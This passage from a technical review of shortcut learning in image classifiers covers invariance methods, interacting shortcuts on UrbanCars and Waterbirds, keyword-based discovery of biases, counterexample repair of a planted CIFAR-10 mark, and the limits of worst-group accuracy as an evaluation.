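Where nobody recorded the source, other information might stand in for it, such as when or where someone took a photograph. Lin and colleagues call this information Z and let an algorithm split the data by some function ρ of it. Under certain technical assumptions, their method finds the core features if two conditions hold:

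$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \;\text{ for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \;\text{ for some } \rho$$

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the label Y, $X_v$ is the core features and $X_s$ is any one of the shortcuts. Z must add no information about the label once the core features are known, and for each shortcut, some split must change how well it predicts the label. The paper also shows that the method fails when either condition does not hold. A split based on the labels violates the first condition, and a split that gives every example its own weight, as environment inference does, can violate it too.

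The choice of Z affects the results. In one task, a model classified land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing. ERM scored 58.3%, while the new method scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as Z and 62.5% with climate data. Climate directly helps to predict land cover, so it violates the first condition. Another task was to detect smiles in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% when Z was one other annotation and 67.3% when it was seven, compared with 75.0% for invariant risk minimization with an ideal split based on gender.

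Upweighting methods instead break the tie by assuming that the network learns the shortcut first. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that the related assumption that a model misclassifies examples without the shortcut is not guaranteed to hold. By the two-worlds argument, nobody can check such an assumption using the training data alone, so it has to come from knowledge of the task.

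### When there is more than one shortcut

Most of the benchmarks are built around a single shortcut. Li and colleagues made UrbanCars to study two at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (an alley or a forest road, for example) matches the label 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow), independently of the background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) gives the size of the training set as 8,000 images, so the numbers should be about:

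| Background | Object | Share | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Wrong | Matches | 4.75% | 380 |
| Matches | Wrong | 4.75% | 380 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.25% | 20 |

Li and colleagues found that methods for reducing one shortcut often increased the model's reliance on another, and compared this to the game Whac-A-Mole. For example, Alavi (2026) reports in *Peel, Don't Whack* that Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 71.2% and closed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds. But it widened the gap for unusual objects, leaving accuracy on those images 16.4 points below accuracy on data like the training data.

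Alavi uses a linear model in which each feature has a strength to explain how this can happen. The margin is the total strength of the features that point to the correct label minus the total strength of those that point to the wrong label, and the prediction is correct if the margin is positive. Suppose the car itself has strength 2, the background 1.5 and the object 2.5. The table shows the margin before and after making one shortcut useless.

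| Image | Both shortcuts in use | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Only the background is wrong | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the object is wrong | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both are wrong | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A sedan in an alley next to a cow is classified correctly at first, because the car and the alley together outweigh the cow. Once the background no longer counts, the cow outweighs the car and the image is misclassified. The model relies on the cow no more than before, but it has lost the background cue that offset it. The lowest margin in the table still improves from −2 to −0.5, so a worst-case summary would show progress or no change. Removing the object cue instead fixes every group, because the car outweighs the background.

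The effect also appears in real networks. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut, and removed each shortcut by editing the training images so that it no longer predicted the label.

| Shortcut removed | Only the background wrong | Only the watermark wrong | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
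| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

More shortcuts make the errors less useful. In another of Alavi's datasets, four shortcuts each matched the label 95% of the time in 8,000 training images of cats and dogs. The expected number of images on which all four are wrong is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05, so there are probably none to upweight. Just Train Twice scored 0.2% on the worst group in this dataset.

Reducing one shortcut doesn't always strengthen the others. Stojnić and colleagues trained an extra layer to hide JPEG compression from several pretrained networks, and this also made the networks less sensitive to resizing and camera type. They note that this contradicts the Whac-A-Mole pattern. The likely reason is that the traces of compression, resizing and camera type all depend on the same fine detail in the pixels, whereas a network can learn to recognize cows and alleys separately.

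### Giving the shortcut a name

If the errors could at least tell people what the shortcut was, they could look for counterexamples or define the groups themselves. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, run a captioning program on the misclassified images of each class and extract the common keywords. They then score each keyword a by

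$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

where sim is the average similarity between the word and a set of images, according to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored −0.09, because birds appear in the correctly classified images too. The keywords describe the counterexamples, so for blond hair the method returns "man" when the shortcut is being a woman.

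Kim and colleagues used the keywords to assign images to groups and then ran group DRO, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on CelebA and 90.7% on Waterbirds. This matches group DRO with the true group labels (90.0% and 89.9%). The method also found correlations that nobody had deliberately added to the data, such as one between bees and flowers that led a classifier to mistake ants on flowers for bees.

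These are strong results, but a person still has to interpret the keywords. "Bee" came up for images labeled "fly" because the labels were wrong, and "desk" came up for images labeled "computer mouse" because the images showed several objects. Kim and colleagues leave the final judgment to the user and warn that captioning programs may describe medical and satellite images poorly.

Other methods use clustering. *Domino* (2022) groups examples by both their content and the model's errors on them, then describes each group in words. FACTS, as *LADDER* (2024) describes it, first makes the model rely more heavily on the shortcut and then clusters its features. *Say My Name* (2024) uses captions instead. It extracts what the descriptions of correctly and incorrectly classified images have in common and ranks keywords by how closely they match it. Le and colleagues cluster a trained network's internal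 features, which doesn't require errors. On CelebA, the clusters corresponded to gender, age and beards, although the network had been trained only on hair color.

Measuring success is hard because it requires already knowing the true groups of failures. *CB-SLICE* (2026) checks whether each cluster comes mostly from one known group. It favors small, pure clusters because a broad group, such as blond men, may contain several distinct problems. A method could therefore score well while leaving most of a group's errors out of the cluster. This measure also doesn't show whether the descriptions help anyone fix a model, and *Domino* left user studies of that to future work.

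Alavi adds a test of whether the named feature affects the model. His procedure compares examples that are difficult for the model with training examples that it classifies most confidently, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses. It then edits the suspected feature and checks whether the model's output changes. The procedure named the background on Waterbirds, gender on CelebA and both shortcuts on UrbanCars. However, under a keyword score fixed in advance, it succeeded on only four of five datasets with a lenient rule and two with a strict one. The strict rule mostly rejected answers because of plurals.

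The test also needs a good control. When the controls were simple changes such as cropping, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one water background for another. Using placebo edits as the controls removed these false positives, though Alavi made that change after seeing the results. In a language task based on MNLI, the procedure confirmed only features of writing style.

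A keyword tool could correctly identify color as a feature the model relies on, but someone who understands the task still has to judge whether the model should rely on it.

### Adding counterexamples

Once people know the shortcut, they can add new examples that contradict it instead of reweighting the old ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They first trained a network on the ordinary images, then continued training with a faint 4×4 mark on every automobile and on no other images. This later phase therefore contained no counterexamples to upweight.

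Shortcut sensitivity is the share of 9,000 test images of other objects whose predicted label changes when the mark is added. It rose from 0.012 before this training to 0.335 after it.

To repair the network, they trained it for five more epochs on a small number of added images and a sample of other training data. About half of the added images showed other objects with the mark, correctly labeled, and the rest showed automobiles without it. One control used the same images without the mark, and another used random images. The table shows how much each set of images reduced the sensitivity.

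| Images added | Counterexamples | Same images, no mark | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

With 50 images, the number chosen in advance for the main comparison, sensitivity fell from 0.335 to about 0.101. The same images without the mark, used as controls, lowered it to about 0.248, so more than a third of the reduction did not depend on the mark. The marked counterexamples account for the remaining 0.146. Adding more control images made no difference, but adding more counterexamples kept lowering sensitivity.

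The advantage was in the same direction in all five runs, giving a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with five runs. Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, but some of that gain may come from the unmarked automobiles, which the matched control also contained. The same updates did no evident harm to a network trained without the mark. Even 200 images left some dependence, with a sensitivity of about 0.058.

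This experiment is a best case, because the researchers planted the mark themselves and could add it to any image. Zhang and colleagues say they did not test whether anyone could discover an unknown error this way. The equivalent repair for the X-rays would be to find images of enlarged hearts taken from back to front, which takes more work but is possible.

Editing existing images takes fewer resources but has its own risks. When Alavi randomized only the backgrounds in the watermarked Waterbirds and let 5% of the edits swap the bird but keep the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Automatically generated edits often changed too little instead. Only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the type of background, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 80.0% with automatic edits, compared with 93.5% with exact edits.

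### What a better worst-group score can hide

Reweighting leaves the dataset unchanged, so an ordinary model trained on it later may learn the same shortcut. A better worst-group score is therefore weak evidence that the data are sound. The score measures only how one trained model performs on predefined groups.

Suppose an auditor labels only the backgrounds in held-out UrbanCars images that have the same proportions as the training data. Of every 200 urban cars on a country background, about 190 have an urban object beside them and 10 have a country one. A model that misclassified only those 10 would score 95% on that group. If the auditor also labeled the objects, those 10 cars would form their own group, and the model's worst-group accuracy would be zero.

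Labeling every combination reveals that failure but can hide a different one. The worst group in UrbanCars is usually the one in which both shortcuts point to the wrong class, so its score is a poor measure of performance on images in which only one does. For this reason, Li and colleagues report a separate gap for each shortcut, and Alavi recommends publishing the accuracy of every group.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, argues more broadly that the usual evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, without checking whether it now uses features relevant to the task. An auditor can partly check this by collecting test data in a different way from the training data, for instance from another hospital or camera. In the X-ray example, 53 such images were enough to expose a problem that neither the training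 errors nor the validation set had shown.
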